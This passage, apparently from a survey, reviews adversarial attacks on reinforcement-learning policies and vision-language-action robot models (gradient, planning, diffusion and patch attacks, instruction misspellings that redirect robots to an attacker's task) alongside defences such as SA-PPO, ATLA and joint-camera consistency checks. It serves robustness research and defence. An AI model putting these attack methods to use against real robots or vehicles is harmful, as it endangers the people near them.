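The negative returns also reflect a different kind of failure. HalfCheetah and Ant earn reward for moving forward. Zhang and colleagues found that the Robust Sarsa attack made them stop, leaving less than a tenth of the clean return, while the SA-RL attack made them run backwards. Almost any sequence of bad actions can stop a robot, but making it run backwards takes a coordinated sequence. Measuring only how far one misreading can change one action would not reveal this difference.

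SA-RL beat PA-AD on HalfCheetah, although both would reach the same result with perfect training. HalfCheetah has only 17 readings, so the smaller search of PA-AD's director is less of an advantage there. PA-AD was much stronger on Ant, which has 111 readings.

Small differences in the table deserve little weight because each row describes only one trained policy. In the 2020 paper, a Hopper policy with the same clean return scored 2,915 under random noise of the same size, rather than 2,101. The gap between MAD and the best planner is much larger than that and appears in all four robots.

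### When the attacker's training fails

The ranking changes for image-based policies. These are the results for undefended DQN policies on four Atari games, averaged over 1,000 episodes:

| Game | ε | Clean | Random noise | MinBest | MAD | Lowest Q-value | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | 21 | −10 | 15 | 14 | 20 | −21 |
| Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 34 | 12 | 22 | 15 | 34 | 9 |
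| RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 44,725 | 17,012 | 36,074 | 5,765 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 95 | 53 | 95 | 88 | 94 | 19 |

On Freeway, SA-RL did almost no damage, while PA-AD, with the same number of training steps, cut the policy's score from 34 to 9. Testing with SA-RL alone would have made the policy look robust. An attack that is optimal in theory can be weak in practice if the search for it fails, so a high score under a learned attack may reflect poor training of the attacker.

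MAD was weaker than MinBest in all four games, probably because a DQN policy uses only its highest-valued action. A perturbation can greatly change the policy's preferences among the other actions without changing which action it takes. Planning mattered more in Boxing than in Freeway, where the best step-by-step attack already left the agent only 12 points. In Boxing, the best step-by-step attack left 53 points and PA-AD left 19.

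The budget for Pong is only about a twentieth of a brightness step, so these results, like those of Huang and colleagues, describe the networks' sensitivity more than a practical attack on a camera.

These results and the policies they tested date from 2021, but the lesson applies to newer tests. For example, the LunarLander figures from Mohan and colleagues (2026) come from gradient attacks that work one step at a time. An attacker who plans over the whole episode with the same budget might do more damage.

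### Choosing when to attack

An attacker can also use fewer perturbations by waiting for critical states. Lin and colleagues (2017) attacked only when the policy strongly preferred one action over another, and showed that much of the loss in their Atari games came from a minority of such states.

The rule can still miss a state where an attack would lead to a much larger loss later. At the robot's junction the Q-values range from 6 to 10, a gap of 4. On the ledge they range from −100 to 9, a gap of 109. An attacker who waits for a gap above 50 does not attack at the junction, so the robot goes straight on and never reaches the ledge. Whether a state is critical therefore depends partly on whether later sensor readings will also be wrong. One brief fault at the junction reduces the return by at most 4, but the loss can reach 110 if an attacker also controls the later readings.

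Lin and colleagues also tried a luring attack, which used a generative model to plan perturbations that would bring the policy to a chosen state. Such an attack could steer the robot to the ledge, provided the attacker already knew to target it.

### Choosing which readings to falsify

A per-reading budget lets the attacker change every sensor, but some sensors matter more than others. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a simulated wheeled robot that has to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. Spreading the perturbation over all the readings made the robot wander slightly, but it still reached the goal. Concentrating the same budget on the readings of what lay ahead made it run into hazards and never reach the goal.

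Their attack, STAR, learns where to concentrate. The direction of each perturbation comes from a gradient, as in the fast gradient sign method. A network trained by reinforcement learning decides which readings receive a large share of ε and which a small one:

perturbation = ε · M(s) · sign(∇J).

Here M(s) is the learned set of weights, all below 1, and J is the loss the attacker tries to raise. The training objective combines the policy's return over the episode with terms that control the randomness of the attacker's and the policy's choices.

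They tested STAR on two simulated four-legged robots, Aliengo and ANYmal, over 20 episodes of up to four seconds each.

| | Aliengo, ε = 0.025 | ANYmal, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward lost to random noise | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Reward lost to the best gradient attack | 28.4% | 38.2% |
| Reward lost to STAR | 33.9% | 45.4% |
| Forward speed lost to STAR | 13.5% | 24.4% |

STAR mainly perturbed the readings for the body's orientation and the front legs, and its perturbations rose and fell with the gait. It thus found which readings and moments mattered without a rule about when to act. It beat the best gradient attack by about four standard errors on ANYmal, but only about two on Aliengo.

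The comparison tests STAR only against random noise and gradient attacks that do not account for the rest of the episode, and leaves out Robust Sarsa, SA-RL and PA-AD. The result therefore supports learning from whole episodes but does not establish that STAR is stronger than the 2021 planners.

The paper's theory adds little support because its conditions for a successful attack use a quantity, δ, that is always zero. This quantity sums, over all actions, the difference between the attacked and clean action probabilities, and each set of probabilities adds up to 1. As a result, the "necessary" condition holds for every attack, and the "sufficient" one holds only for attacks that leave the policy's behaviour unchanged.

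### Changing what the image shows

Every attack described so far keeps the sensor reading within a fixed distance of the true value. In Pong, for example, the slightly altered image still shows the ball in its true position, but the network responds to it wrongly. SHIFT, the attack in Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, instead produces a clean-looking image of a different situation.

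A diffusion model learns from recordings of the task to produce the next frame from the last four frames and actions. During an attack, each denoising step also moves the image in the direction that lowers Q(s, π(ŝ)). A second network, trained to reconstruct ordinary frames, corrects images that begin to look unnatural. The attacker knows the true state, the policy and its Q-function.

SHIFT has two versions. SHIFT-O generates each frame from the true history. When a car approached a pedestrian crossing in the AirSim driving simulator, SHIFT-O removed the people and bicycles and left the rest of the scene in place. SHIFT-I generates each frame from the false frames already shown, so the policy receives a consistent but imaginary drive. In the same example, SHIFT-I made it look as if the car had already passed the crossing.

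The results for undefended DQN policies, over ten runs, were:

| Task | Clean | SHIFT-O, every step | SHIFT-O, at most a quarter of steps | SHIFT-I, every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | −21 | −20.8 | −21 |
| Freeway | 34.1 | 1.2 | 19.6 | 12.2 |
| Doom | 75.4 | −354 | 55 | −318 |
| AirSim | 40.3 | 9.8 | 20.8 | 6.2 |

Against an undefended policy, SHIFT is no stronger than older attacks. Zhang and colleagues had already reduced an ordinary DQN policy's Freeway score from 34 to 0 with a ten-step gradient attack at 1/255. SHIFT matters mainly because it also works on policies trained to resist such noise. It picks each image to minimize the Q-value, assuming that later readings are clean, so it isn't a planning attack in the sense of SA-RL. Robust Sarsa has the same objective but uses a different set of allowed images.

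The column for a quarter of the steps is a new test of critical states, in which SHIFT-O attacked only when the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values was among the largest so far. This caused nearly all of the full attack's damage in Pong, 64% in AirSim, 44% in Freeway and only 5% in Doom. The Pong figure may overstate how well the selective attack works, because the score can't fall below −21 and the full attack may have done more than it needed to get there. But the Doom result is a counterexample to the idea that a few well-chosen moments are always enough. Either the damage there required sustained deception or the Q-value gap was a poor way to choose the moments.

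### Are SHIFT's perturbations still small?

By some measures, SHIFT's perturbations are smaller than ordinary noise. Structural similarity is a score that equals 1 for identical images. In a test against a defended policy in Freeway, it was 0.9990 for SHIFT-O and 0.990 for SHIFT-I, compared with 0.9972 for a gradient attack at 1/255 and 0.746 for one at 15/255.

These scores average over the whole image, so they are high when a change covers a small area. Such a change can still be large under the budgets that the other attacks obey. Erasing a 20-pixel object that differs from the background by half the brightness range alters 0.3% of an 84 × 84 frame, but it needs an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, about 127 times the usual 1/255. In the ℓ2 norm the change is 2.2, compared with 0.33 for moving every pixel by 1/255.

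Sun and colleagues replace the budget with a requirement that the image be realistic, meaning close to some frame that the task could produce. They count its meaning as changed if the nearest such frame is not the true one. By that definition, almost every false reading in the robot experiments changes the meaning too, because a joint angle that is two degrees off is an ordinary reading of a slightly different posture. But that false posture is close to the real one, whereas an image with a missing pedestrian shows a very different situation from the real one, even if removing the pedestrian changes only a few pixels.

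SHIFT is therefore weak evidence about how small sensing errors compound, but it is a reasonable model of a perception system that misses an object altogether. In that case, a policy that sees only the current image has nothing to correct, because driving on is the right response to an empty crossing. A policy with memory could notice that under SHIFT-O the pedestrians vanish from one frame to the next, which real pedestrians don't do. SHIFT-I avoids such jumps, but a single true frame would expose it. Sun and colleagues know of no attack that changes the meaning while staying consistent with both the earlier frames and the true scene, and they leave a better compromise as an open problem.

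## Do the effects carry over to robots and vehicles?

Most of the attacks described so far targeted small networks that play Atari games or move simulated legged robots. Many newer robots run vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These models can drift like other policies trained to imitate demonstrations.

Researchers test most VLA models on LIBERO's simulated tabletop tasks. The experiments below use four of its suites, with ten tasks each. In Spatial, the robot picks up a bowl from different places, and in Object it puts different groceries in a basket. Goal includes tasks such as opening a drawer or turning on a stove, and Long has longer tasks, such as putting two coffee pots on a stove. An episode counts as a success only if the robot finishes the task in time, so the success rate depends on the whole trajectory.

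### Small changes to every pixel

*Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (2026) reports a gradient attack on OpenVLA, a VLA model with open weights. On the Spatial suite, the model completed all six episodes with clean images. It completed five when the attack could change each pixel by up to 2/255, four at 4/255, two at 8/255 and none at 16/255. Six episodes are too few to establish any effect at 2/255. Across the four suites, the attack at 8/255 cut successes from 19 to 4 out of 24, a drop too large to be chance.

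*Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that make a robot complete a different task of the attacker's choice, which is harder than making it fail. For example, the robot might turn on the stove when the user had told it to move an object. The attacker adds one fixed pattern to every camera image in an episode, changing no pixel by more than 8/255. Because the pattern stays the same, it resembles a persistent offset more than noise. Random patterns of the same size almost never redirected the robot.

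### Recorded images or live rollouts?

Ye and colleagues compared two ways of finding the pattern. The older method starts with recordings of the robot doing the attacker's task. It adjusts the pattern until the model outputs the recorded actions when given the user's instruction and the altered recordings. Their own method, TRACO, runs the robot with the current pattern and records the states it reaches. It then gives the same model those states and the attacker's instruction to get target actions, adjusts the pattern to produce those actions, and runs the robot again. TRACO concentrates on the point where the robot stops making progress. Both methods need the model's gradients.

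The table gives the share of episodes in which the robot completed the attacker's task. Each figure is based on 250 episodes per model. The attacker built the pattern using the "seen" object layouts but not the "unseen" ones.

| Model | Recorded images, seen | Live rollouts, seen | Recorded images, unseen | Live rollouts, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PI | 54.8% | 89.2% | 45.6% | 79.6% |
| GR00T | 63.2% | 96.4% | 60.0% | 93.6% |
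| LangForce | 76.4% | 89.6% | 77.6% | 81.6% |
| FAST | 11.6% | 56.8% | 8.8% | 45.2% |
| OFT | 28.4% | 94.0% | 24.0% | 79.6% |
| Average | 46.9% | 85.2% | 43.2% | 75.9% |

Optimising over live rollouts raised the success rate by 38 percentage points on seen layouts and 33 on unseen ones. For the PI model, TRACO took about 89 minutes per task, compared with 396 for the older method, so extra computing time doesn't explain the gain. However, TRACO also needed about 50 trial runs of the robot.

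The older method already uses images from whole recorded episodes rather than isolated frames, so the two methods differ in whether the images come from states that the attacked robot actually reaches. In a separate test on PI, again with unseen layouts, a version that kept its original images reached 35.2%. Replacing those images with ones from the latest rollouts raised this to 54.8%, and concentrating on the point where progress stalled raised it to 79.6%. More than half of the gain therefore came from choosing which moments to work on, which also requires watching the rollouts.

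In one scene, three patterns from the older method matched the target actions on the recorded images more closely than TRACO's pattern did, but only TRACO's succeeded when the robot ran. The attacker has the same problem as someone training a policy by imitation, and TRACO's remedy resembles DAgger. But DAgger also keeps the data from earlier rounds, and keeping it here cut the success rate on unseen layouts from 54.8% to 30.0%. Ye and colleagues suggest that the current pattern may no longer lead the robot to the states recorded in earlier rounds.

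Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, found a similar effect with text. They made small changes to the instruction, such as misspelling "stove" as "staove", and redirected the robot more than 90% of the time on seven of nine VLA models. They also derived a bound on how far the robot ends up from where the attacker wants it after K decisions:

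L_u Σₖ αᴷ⁻¹⁻ᵏ εₖ.

Here εₖ is the gap between the robot's action at decision k and the action the attacker wants at that point, and L_u is how strongly an action affects the next state. The factor α combines the sensitivity of the dynamics with that of the target behaviour. If α is 1.1 and K is 50, a mismatch at the first decision counts about 107 times as much in the bound as one at the last. This is a Lipschitz bound and can be as pessimistic as those for sensing errors. It still shows why a score on fixed images can mislead, since each εₖ depends on the state the attacked robot has reached by then.

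### Visible patches and objects

Many attacks on VLA models use a patch, which covers a small part of the image but can change the pixels there by any amount, so the perturbation can be very large in ℓ∞ norm.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) reports attacks on π0-FAST, a variant of the VLA model π0. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, studied an attacker who sees only the start of an episode before designing the patch. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, placed a patterned sphere with a 3 cm radius in the robot's workspace. They used RoboTwin, a simulator for two-armed robots, and tested π0 and another VLA model, RDT. Wang, Li and Xu (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, tried several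 published patches before testing a defence. These are the results in simulation, averaged over tasks:

| Source | Model | Setting | Attack | Success before | Success under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hidden in Plain Sight* | π0-FAST | LIBERO | Patch | 85.5% | 0% |
| Wang, Li and Xu | OpenVLA | LIBERO | Seven patches | 68% | 0–5% |
| Wang, Li and Xu | π0 | LIBERO | Three patches | 92% | 21–82% |
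| Wang, Han and colleagues | OpenVLA | LIBERO | Patch of 42 × 42 pixels | Not given | 19% |
| Yang and colleagues | π0 | RoboTwin, plain scenes | Sphere | 77% | 37% |
| Yang and colleagues | π0 | RoboTwin, cluttered scenes | Sphere | 36% | 2% |
| Yang and colleagues | RDT | RoboTwin, plain scenes | Sphere | 60% | 27% |
| Yang and colleagues | RDT | RoboTwin, cluttered scenes | Sphere | 33% | 2% |

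An unfamiliar object in view may cause part of such a drop, whatever its pattern. *Hidden in Plain Sight* includes a control for this. A patch without an adversarial pattern raised the failure rate from 14.5% to 20.8%, while the adversarial patch raised it to 100%. Yang and colleagues report no such control for their sphere.

The 19% for OpenVLA is hard to compare with the other figures. OpenVLA failed only 12% of Long episodes under a weaker patch in the same experiments, but Wang, Li and Xu found that it failed 47% of them with no attack. The two groups may have used different versions of the model or counted failures differently.

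Patches are also a poor test of how small errors grow, because the first error is often large. Wang, Han and colleagues found that, in most cases on the Long suite, the patch changed the robot's direction of movement by 30 to 60 degrees at the first frame after it appeared. They found the Spatial suite harder to disrupt and suggest that its short, tightly constrained movements let the robot correct small deviations before the end. That is plausible, but their patch failed about as often on the Goal suite, where episodes can run for 300 steps, compared with 220 on Spatial.

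Live rollouts helped much less with patches than with changes to every pixel. On LIBERO, TRACO's patches redirected the robot in 50.6% of episodes with unseen layouts, compared with 46.2% for patches based on recordings. On OFT, TRACO's patches did worse than those based on recordings. The two experiments used different tasks, so the type of perturbation may not fully explain the difference.

### Does feedback correct a fault or spread it?

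*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tests 17 robot policies on eight LIBERO tasks with 42 kinds of disturbance. The 20 kinds that begin during an episode lowered success by 26.5 percentage points on average.

Some of the 22 kinds of disturbance that are present from the start affect only the camera. With degraded images (for instance noisy, blurred or compressed), the VLA model π0.5 succeeded in 92% of episodes, against 93% normally. With a fixed error in the camera's position, angle or calibration, it failed every episode in all four suites. This fits the earlier distinction between noise and persistent offsets, although the benchmark doesn't make the two disturbances equal in size. But degraded images cut the success rate of another policy, FastWAM, from 98% to 10%.

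A further experiment tested whether new images help a policy after a disturbance. The policy either keeps receiving new images (live feedback) or receives only the last image from before the disturbance for about an eighth of the length of a normal episode (frozen feedback). Each cell below gives the success rate with live feedback, then with frozen feedback.

| Policy | No disturbance | Camera moves | Camera cuts out | Obstacle in the path | Object dropped |
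|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97 / 48% | 38 / 21% | 57 / 41% | 17 / 14% | 18 / 1% |
| π0.5 | 93 / 86% | 16 / 39% | 66 / 84% | 21 / 41% | 65 / 19% |
| Anchor-Align | 91 / 74% | 12 / 19% | 39 / 58% | 14 / 26% | 22 / 13% |
| FastWAM | 98 / 92% | 17 / 31% | 90 / 91% | 18 / 36% | 38 / 19% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98 / 92% | 76 / 86% | 81 / 90% | 9 / 50% | 33 / 4% |

When the robot dropped the object, all five policies did better with live images because these showed where the object had gone. When only the camera was at fault, feedback often did harm. Four of the five policies did better with an old but accurate image, although the difference was negligible for FastWAM when the camera cut out. For the exception, OpenVLA-OFT, freezing the image alone halved the success rate.

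The obstacle result doesn't fit this explanation, because live images showed the obstacle accurately and four policies still did better without them. The policies had probably learned little about how to react to an obstacle, so the unfamiliar view led to bad actions. A moved camera also produces unfamiliar images, so the experiment can't separate the harm caused by false information from the harm caused by unfamiliar information.

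The benchmark's summary score is the gain in success rate from using live instead of frozen images during a disturbance, minus the same gain without a disturbance. The score can therefore be negative even when live images help. When the target object moved, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 5.4% of episodes with live images and none with frozen ones, but it scored −46.1 points because live images raise its success rate by 51.5 points when there is no disturbance.

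Observing more often didn't reliably help. Across five disturbances, average success was 21.6% when the policies executed all their predicted actions before observing again, 24.1% when they executed half, and 19.2% when they executed about an eighth. Pausing the robot after a disturbance appeared to help much more, raising the average success of four policies by 19 to 28 points. But π0.5 succeeded in 93.1% of paused runs for each of ten disturbances, almost the same as with no disturbance. This suggests that those disturbances had little effect once the robot resumed, so the gain may be weak evidence of recovery from a lasting fault.

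### Steering errors and lane departures

For a car, researchers can measure both the steering error at each frame and how far the car leaves its lane. *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models* (2022) argued that lane detectors should ultimately be judged by the car's largest sideways distance from the lane centre when detection and steering run in a closed loop. *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (2021) counted an attack as successful if it moved the car more than 0.735 m within 2.5 seconds, the average driver's reaction time. A car that starts in the centre of a 3.6 m highway lane would touch the line after moving that far.

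According to the displacement formula from Ghalan and colleagues, a constant steering error of 0.1 degrees is enough to do this in their car at 20 metres per second (about 45 mph) if nothing corrects it for 2.5 seconds. That error would probably count as negligible in a test that scores each frame separately.

The effect also depends on how the controller responds. *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (2021) reports simulated drives at 20 metres per second with an adversarial patch on the road. The patch pushed a car running OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, 0.8 to 1.2 m off course, far enough to leave the lane. With a modified system that accounted for the uncertainty of its predictions, the car strayed by only 0.1 to 0.4 m and stayed in the lane.

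*Robust Offset-Free Lane-Keeping Control Framework for Vision-Only Automated Vehicles* (2026) describes a control loop that absorbed noise up to a limit. In the most tolerant configuration, the car kept its lane for a full lap with noise of up to 1.8% on one track and 2.0% on another. It left the lane on the curves when noise reached 2.0% on the first track and 2.3% on the second. Averaging results across low and high noise levels would hide how abrupt this change is. The noise was random, so an adversary might cause a failure at a lower level.

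*Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) measures how much a perturbation changes the steering prediction on each frame and how far the vehicle strays from its normal path. It treats leaving a straight road through accumulated sideways error as a separate type of failure. Its averages for the driven path exclude failed runs, so they need to be read alongside the number of failures, because a perturbation that often sends the vehicle off the road can still have good averages.

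### Physical robots

The studies that tested visual attacks on physical arms all used visible patches or objects. None made small changes to every pixel, which would require intercepting the images between the camera and the model.

| Source | Robot | Attack | Trials per condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Han and colleagues | ROKAE arm | Printed patch, 18 × 18 cm | 50 | Success fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another |
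| Wang, Li and Xu | WidowX arm | Patch | 20 | Success fell from 19 trials to 5 |
| Yang and colleagues | Two-armed Aloha | Printed sphere, 3 cm radius | Not given | Average success fell from 43% to 18% for RDT and from 60% to 28% for π0 |
| Ye and colleagues | SO-101 arm | Printed patch | 15 | Robot did the attacker's task in 8 trials with TRACO's patch and 4 with the older method's |

The drops in the first two rows are far too large to be due to chance, so patches can disrupt a physical robot. The evidence that optimising over live rollouts helps on hardware is much weaker. If TRACO and the older method were equally good, a gap of at least four successes in 15 trials would appear about a quarter of the time. The experiments also cover only nine tasks, so they can't show how often a robot in ordinary use would fail.

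### Checking the camera against the joints

Patches that work across many tasks often make a VLA model mislocate the robot. Some make the model detect a phantom arm, while others keep it from detecting the real one. Wang, Li and Xu (November 2026) built a defence on this observation. A robot's joint sensors don't depend on its camera, so software can use the joint angles, the arm's shape and the camera's calibration to work out where the arm should appear in the image. The defence compares this position with where the model's visual features place the arm. If the two disagree too much, it hides the most suspicious parts of the image from the model, which needs no retraining.

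The table gives LIBERO success rates without and then with the defence. The middle column shows the average over seven patches and an added image of a second arm for OpenVLA, and over three patches and the second-arm image for π0.

| Model and suite | Under attack | Clean images |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 2 → 66% | 78 → 79% |
| OpenVLA, Object | 1 → 69% | 73 → 73% |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 2 → 69% | 68 → 65% |
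| OpenVLA, Long | 1 → 46% | 53 → 55% |
| π0, Spatial | 49 → 88% | 95 → 94% |
| π0, Object | 70 → 97% | 95 → 94% |
| π0, Goal | 64 → 90% | 93 → 94% |
| π0, Long | 42 → 81% | 85 → 85% |

The defence therefore restored most of the lost performance and had almost no effect on performance when there was no attack. The figures under attack may be slightly optimistic, because the test appears from its description to have used only attacks that the detector had caught. On the physical WidowX arm, the defence detected the patch in all 20 trials and the robot completed 16 of them, compared with 5 without it.

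Wang, Li and Xu also tested two attackers who adapted to the defence, using OpenVLA on the Spatial suite. One tried to leave the model's view of the robot unchanged. The other knew exactly how the detector worked and designed the patch to keep the detection score low. For both attackers, patches that did serious damage were easy to detect, and patches that avoided detection did little more harm than random noise. This is encouraging, but both attacks built on a method that maximises the action error on recorded frames. An attacker who optimised the patch over live rollouts might do more damage while avoiding detection.

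Wang, Li and Xu acknowledge that the defence can also miss attacks that change where the model locates an object but not where it locates the robot. The 10 mm error in the object's position that Malili studied would probably pass the check, because the joint readings would still match the robot's position in the image.

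## Which defences hold up?

Comparing camera and joint readings only catches errors in the robot's own apparent position. Most other defences change how the policy trains, and the obvious one is to attack the policy during training so that it learns to cope. In 2020 Zhang and colleagues tried this with PPO on Hopper. At half of the training steps, they replaced the true reading with the one that had the lowest value V(ŝ) within the perturbation budget. With no attack during testing, the resulting policy scored 174 points per episode, compared with 3,168 for ordinary PPO. When they attacked every training step, the score fell to 6.

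The same training reduced a two-legged walker's return from 4,620 to −11 and a humanoid's from 5,271 to 234. But the attack was weak, lowering a fully trained walker's return by less than 1%.

### Why training under attack can fail

An image classifier trained on attacked photographs still gets the correct label for each one. A reinforcement learning policy instead learns by comparing the rewards its own actions earn, and an attack changes which states those actions lead to. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* that perturbations compound along the trajectory until the policy can't do the task and loses the feedback it needs to improve. For example, if each attacked step has a 1% chance of toppling a hopping robot, episodes last 100 steps on average and only about one in 23,000 reaches step 1,000, so the policy rarely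 receives the rewards that good hopping earns.

An attack can also make the task impossible for any policy. Schott and colleagues give the example of a narrow bridge, where a badly wrong reading makes crossing virtually impossible, however long the policy trains. On open ground, a policy can recover from the same error.

This explanation fits the 2020 collapse, although those experiments did not isolate the cause. Collapse is not inevitable, however. In 2021 Zhang and colleagues again trained Hopper policies against an attack of this kind, and a typical one learned to hop, earning 2,755 points without an attack. But it earned only 291 under the strongest of six attacks, less than half of what ordinary PPO earned.

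### Attacks that leave something to learn

Schott and colleagues' remedy is to adjust the size of the attack to the state. They allow an attack at state s and action a only if

Q_attacked ≥ Q_worst + α(Q_clean − Q_worst).

All three values are the best returns achievable from that point: one under the attack in question, one under the strongest allowed attack (Q_worst) and one without an attack (Q_clean). Each assumes a policy adapted to that condition. If Q_clean is 100, Q_worst is 20 and α is 0.6, a policy adapted to the attack must still be able to achieve a return of at least 68. This permits large perturbations on open ground but only small ones on the bridge.

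Nobody can compute these returns exactly for a robot, so the method estimates them for a reference policy that slowly follows the policy being trained. A network predicts the return for 40 possible attack sizes, and the method finds the largest size that satisfies the condition. It then draws the actual size at random, mostly below that limit, and uses a gradient to choose the attack's direction.

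The tests used HalfCheetah, with three training runs per setting. Policies trained with α between 0.3 and 0.7 kept high returns across the range of attack sizes, and 0.6 worked best. Policies trained at one fixed attack size performed well only against attacks of about that size. Policies trained with randomly drawn attack sizes withstood a broader range, but they scored lower than the α = 0.6 policy both with and without an attack.

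Training always started from a policy that could already run, so the experiment doesn't show that the method would have worked for training Hopper from scratch. The main tests also used the same gradient attack as training, and that attack doesn't account for how a perturbation affects later steps.

### Penalising changes in the action

SA-PPO, the defence in the 2020 paper, keeps the attack out of the episode altogether. The policy acts on clean readings while it trains, so the rewards remain informative, and the attack enters only through an extra term in the training loss:

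½ Σₛ max (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s)).

The sum is over the states visited in training, and the maximum is over all readings ŝ within the budget. As in the MAD attack, μ is the policy's average action and Σ is the covariance of the action's random variation. The term is large if some allowed misreading would change the action a lot. A weight κ sets how much the term counts against return.

The penalty comes from the bound on lost return. This bound is proportional to D, the largest difference between the action probabilities at s and ŝ. D is at most the square root of half the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of that difference. For normal distributions with the same covariance, this divergence is the expression inside the sum, including the ½. Because the bound is so loose, a small penalty does not guarantee a good return under attack.

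Each training step has to solve the inner maximisation before it can reduce the result. Zhang and colleagues did this in two ways. The first takes noisy gradient steps toward a bad reading, but can miss the worst one. The second, convex relaxation, replaces each nonlinear unit of the network with linear upper and lower bounds. This gives an upper bound on the true maximum, and training lowers that bound.

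SA-DQN applies the same idea to policies that choose the action with the highest Q-value. If a* is the best action for the clean reading, the penalty at each state is

max { max [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*)], −c },

where the inner maximum runs over all allowed readings and all actions other than a*. The penalty stops falling once a* wins by at least a small margin c after every allowed reading.

In Pong, a ten-step gradient attack with a budget of 1/255 reduced ordinary DQN's score to −21, while SA-DQN kept its perfect score of 21. In BankHeist, another Atari game, SA-DQN scored 1,006 under attack, compared with 56 for DQN. SA-PPO raised the humanoid's return from 884 to 6,074 under the strongest of five attacks, and from 5,271 to 6,624 without an attack.

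### Training against a learned attacker

A smooth policy may still choose a route on which small mistakes do serious harm. The 2021 paper tries to remove that weakness with alternating training, or ATLA. The policy first trains with PPO on readings altered by a fixed attacker. Then the policy is held fixed while the attacker trains to maximize the negative of the policy's reward. The two steps alternate until training ends. Because the attacker starts untrained and improves alongside the policy, it may leave the policy enough reward to learn from early on.

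Against a fixed attacker, the policy faces a partially observable MDP, in which memory is useful. In the gridworld of Zhang and colleagues, the attacker kept the ordinary policy away from its target, but a controller with eight memory states, computed for that attacker, got close to the best possible reward. For the robots, they used an LSTM, a network that carries information from one step to the next.

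The table compares the parts of the method. Each figure is the return under the strongest of six attacks for the policy with median robustness among 21 training runs.

| Training | Hopper | Walker | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 636 | 1,086 | −660 | −872 |
| Memory only | 784 | 1,259 | −886 | −513 |
| Smoothness penalty only (SA-PPO) | 1,076 | 2,908 | 3,028 | 2,511 |
| Learned attacker only | 976 | 2,213 | 2,170 | 33 |
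| Learned attacker and memory | 1,224 | 3,219 | 2,485 | 716 |
| All three | 1,772 | 3,239 | 4,806 | 3,765 |

Memory alone gave little protection, since ordinary training doesn't reward a policy for using it against false readings. In Zhang and colleagues' figures, SA-PPO beats training against a learned attacker alone on Hopper and Walker, although their text claims the reverse. The smoothness penalty provided most of the protection in Ant, which has 111 readings, but in Walker it added almost nothing when a policy with memory was trained against a learned attacker.

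### What a stronger attack did to these scores

Later in 2021, the planning attack PA-AD produced much more damaging perturbations. In the table, "ATLA" is the version with memory and the smoothness penalty. PA-ATLA trains the policy against PA-AD instead. "Earlier attacks" gives the lowest return across random noise, MAD, Robust Sarsa and SA-RL.

| Robot | Defence | Clean | Earlier attacks | PA-AD |
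|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | SA-PPO | 3,705 | 1,076 | 856 |
| Hopper | ATLA | 3,291 | 1,772 | 1,232 |
| Hopper | PA-ATLA | 3,449 | 1,529 | 2,521 |
| Walker | SA-PPO | 4,487 | 2,908 | 1,042 |
| Walker | ATLA | 3,842 | 3,239 | 1,224 |
| Walker | PA-ATLA | 4,178 | 3,450 | 2,248 |
| HalfCheetah | SA-PPO | 3,632 | 3,028 | 2,512 |
| HalfCheetah | ATLA | 6,157 | 4,806 | 2,576 |
| HalfCheetah | PA-ATLA | 6,289 | 4,872 | 3,840 |
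| Ant | SA-PPO | 4,292 | 2,511 | −1,296 |
| Ant | ATLA | 5,359 | 3,765 | 220 |
| Ant | PA-ATLA | 5,469 | 3,694 | 2,986 |

Under earlier attacks in Ant, SA-PPO had seemed to keep more than half of its clean return, but under PA-AD the robot went backwards. ATLA's return fell from 70% of its clean value to 4%. The policies and the budget were the same, so the earlier scores were higher because the attacks were weaker.

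The same caution applies to PA-ATLA, which has an advantage against the kind of attacker it trained with. On Hopper, the older SA-RL attack reduced its return more than PA-AD did. Even so, when each defence is judged by its worst result, PA-ATLA did best on Walker, HalfCheetah and Ant, and it beat ATLA's 1,232 on Hopper. Its worst attack still reduced its return by between 39% and 56% compared with no attack.

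### Estimating the worst case without an attacker

Training a second network to attack is expensive, and the two-sided training can be unstable. WocaR-RL (2022) instead estimates how low the return could go, without building an attacker. For each state s′, it works out the set of actions that some misreading within budget could make the policy take. Convex relaxation gives a set that is sure to contain them all. A second value network W then learns from the equation

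W(s, a) = E[r + γ min W(s′, a′)],

where the minimum runs over the actions a′ in that set. The policy trains to raise W as well as its ordinary return.

W accounts for later misreadings, unlike an ordinary Q-value. For the delivery robot at the junction, the path beside the ledge has a Q-value of 9 but a worst-case value of −100. Training with W therefore favours a policy that no allowed misreading at the junction can send toward the ledge. W can be too low, because the relaxed set may include actions that no misreading could cause. *TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) applies the same construction to safety costs instead of rewards, with a maximum in place of the minimum.

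### Building the limit into the network

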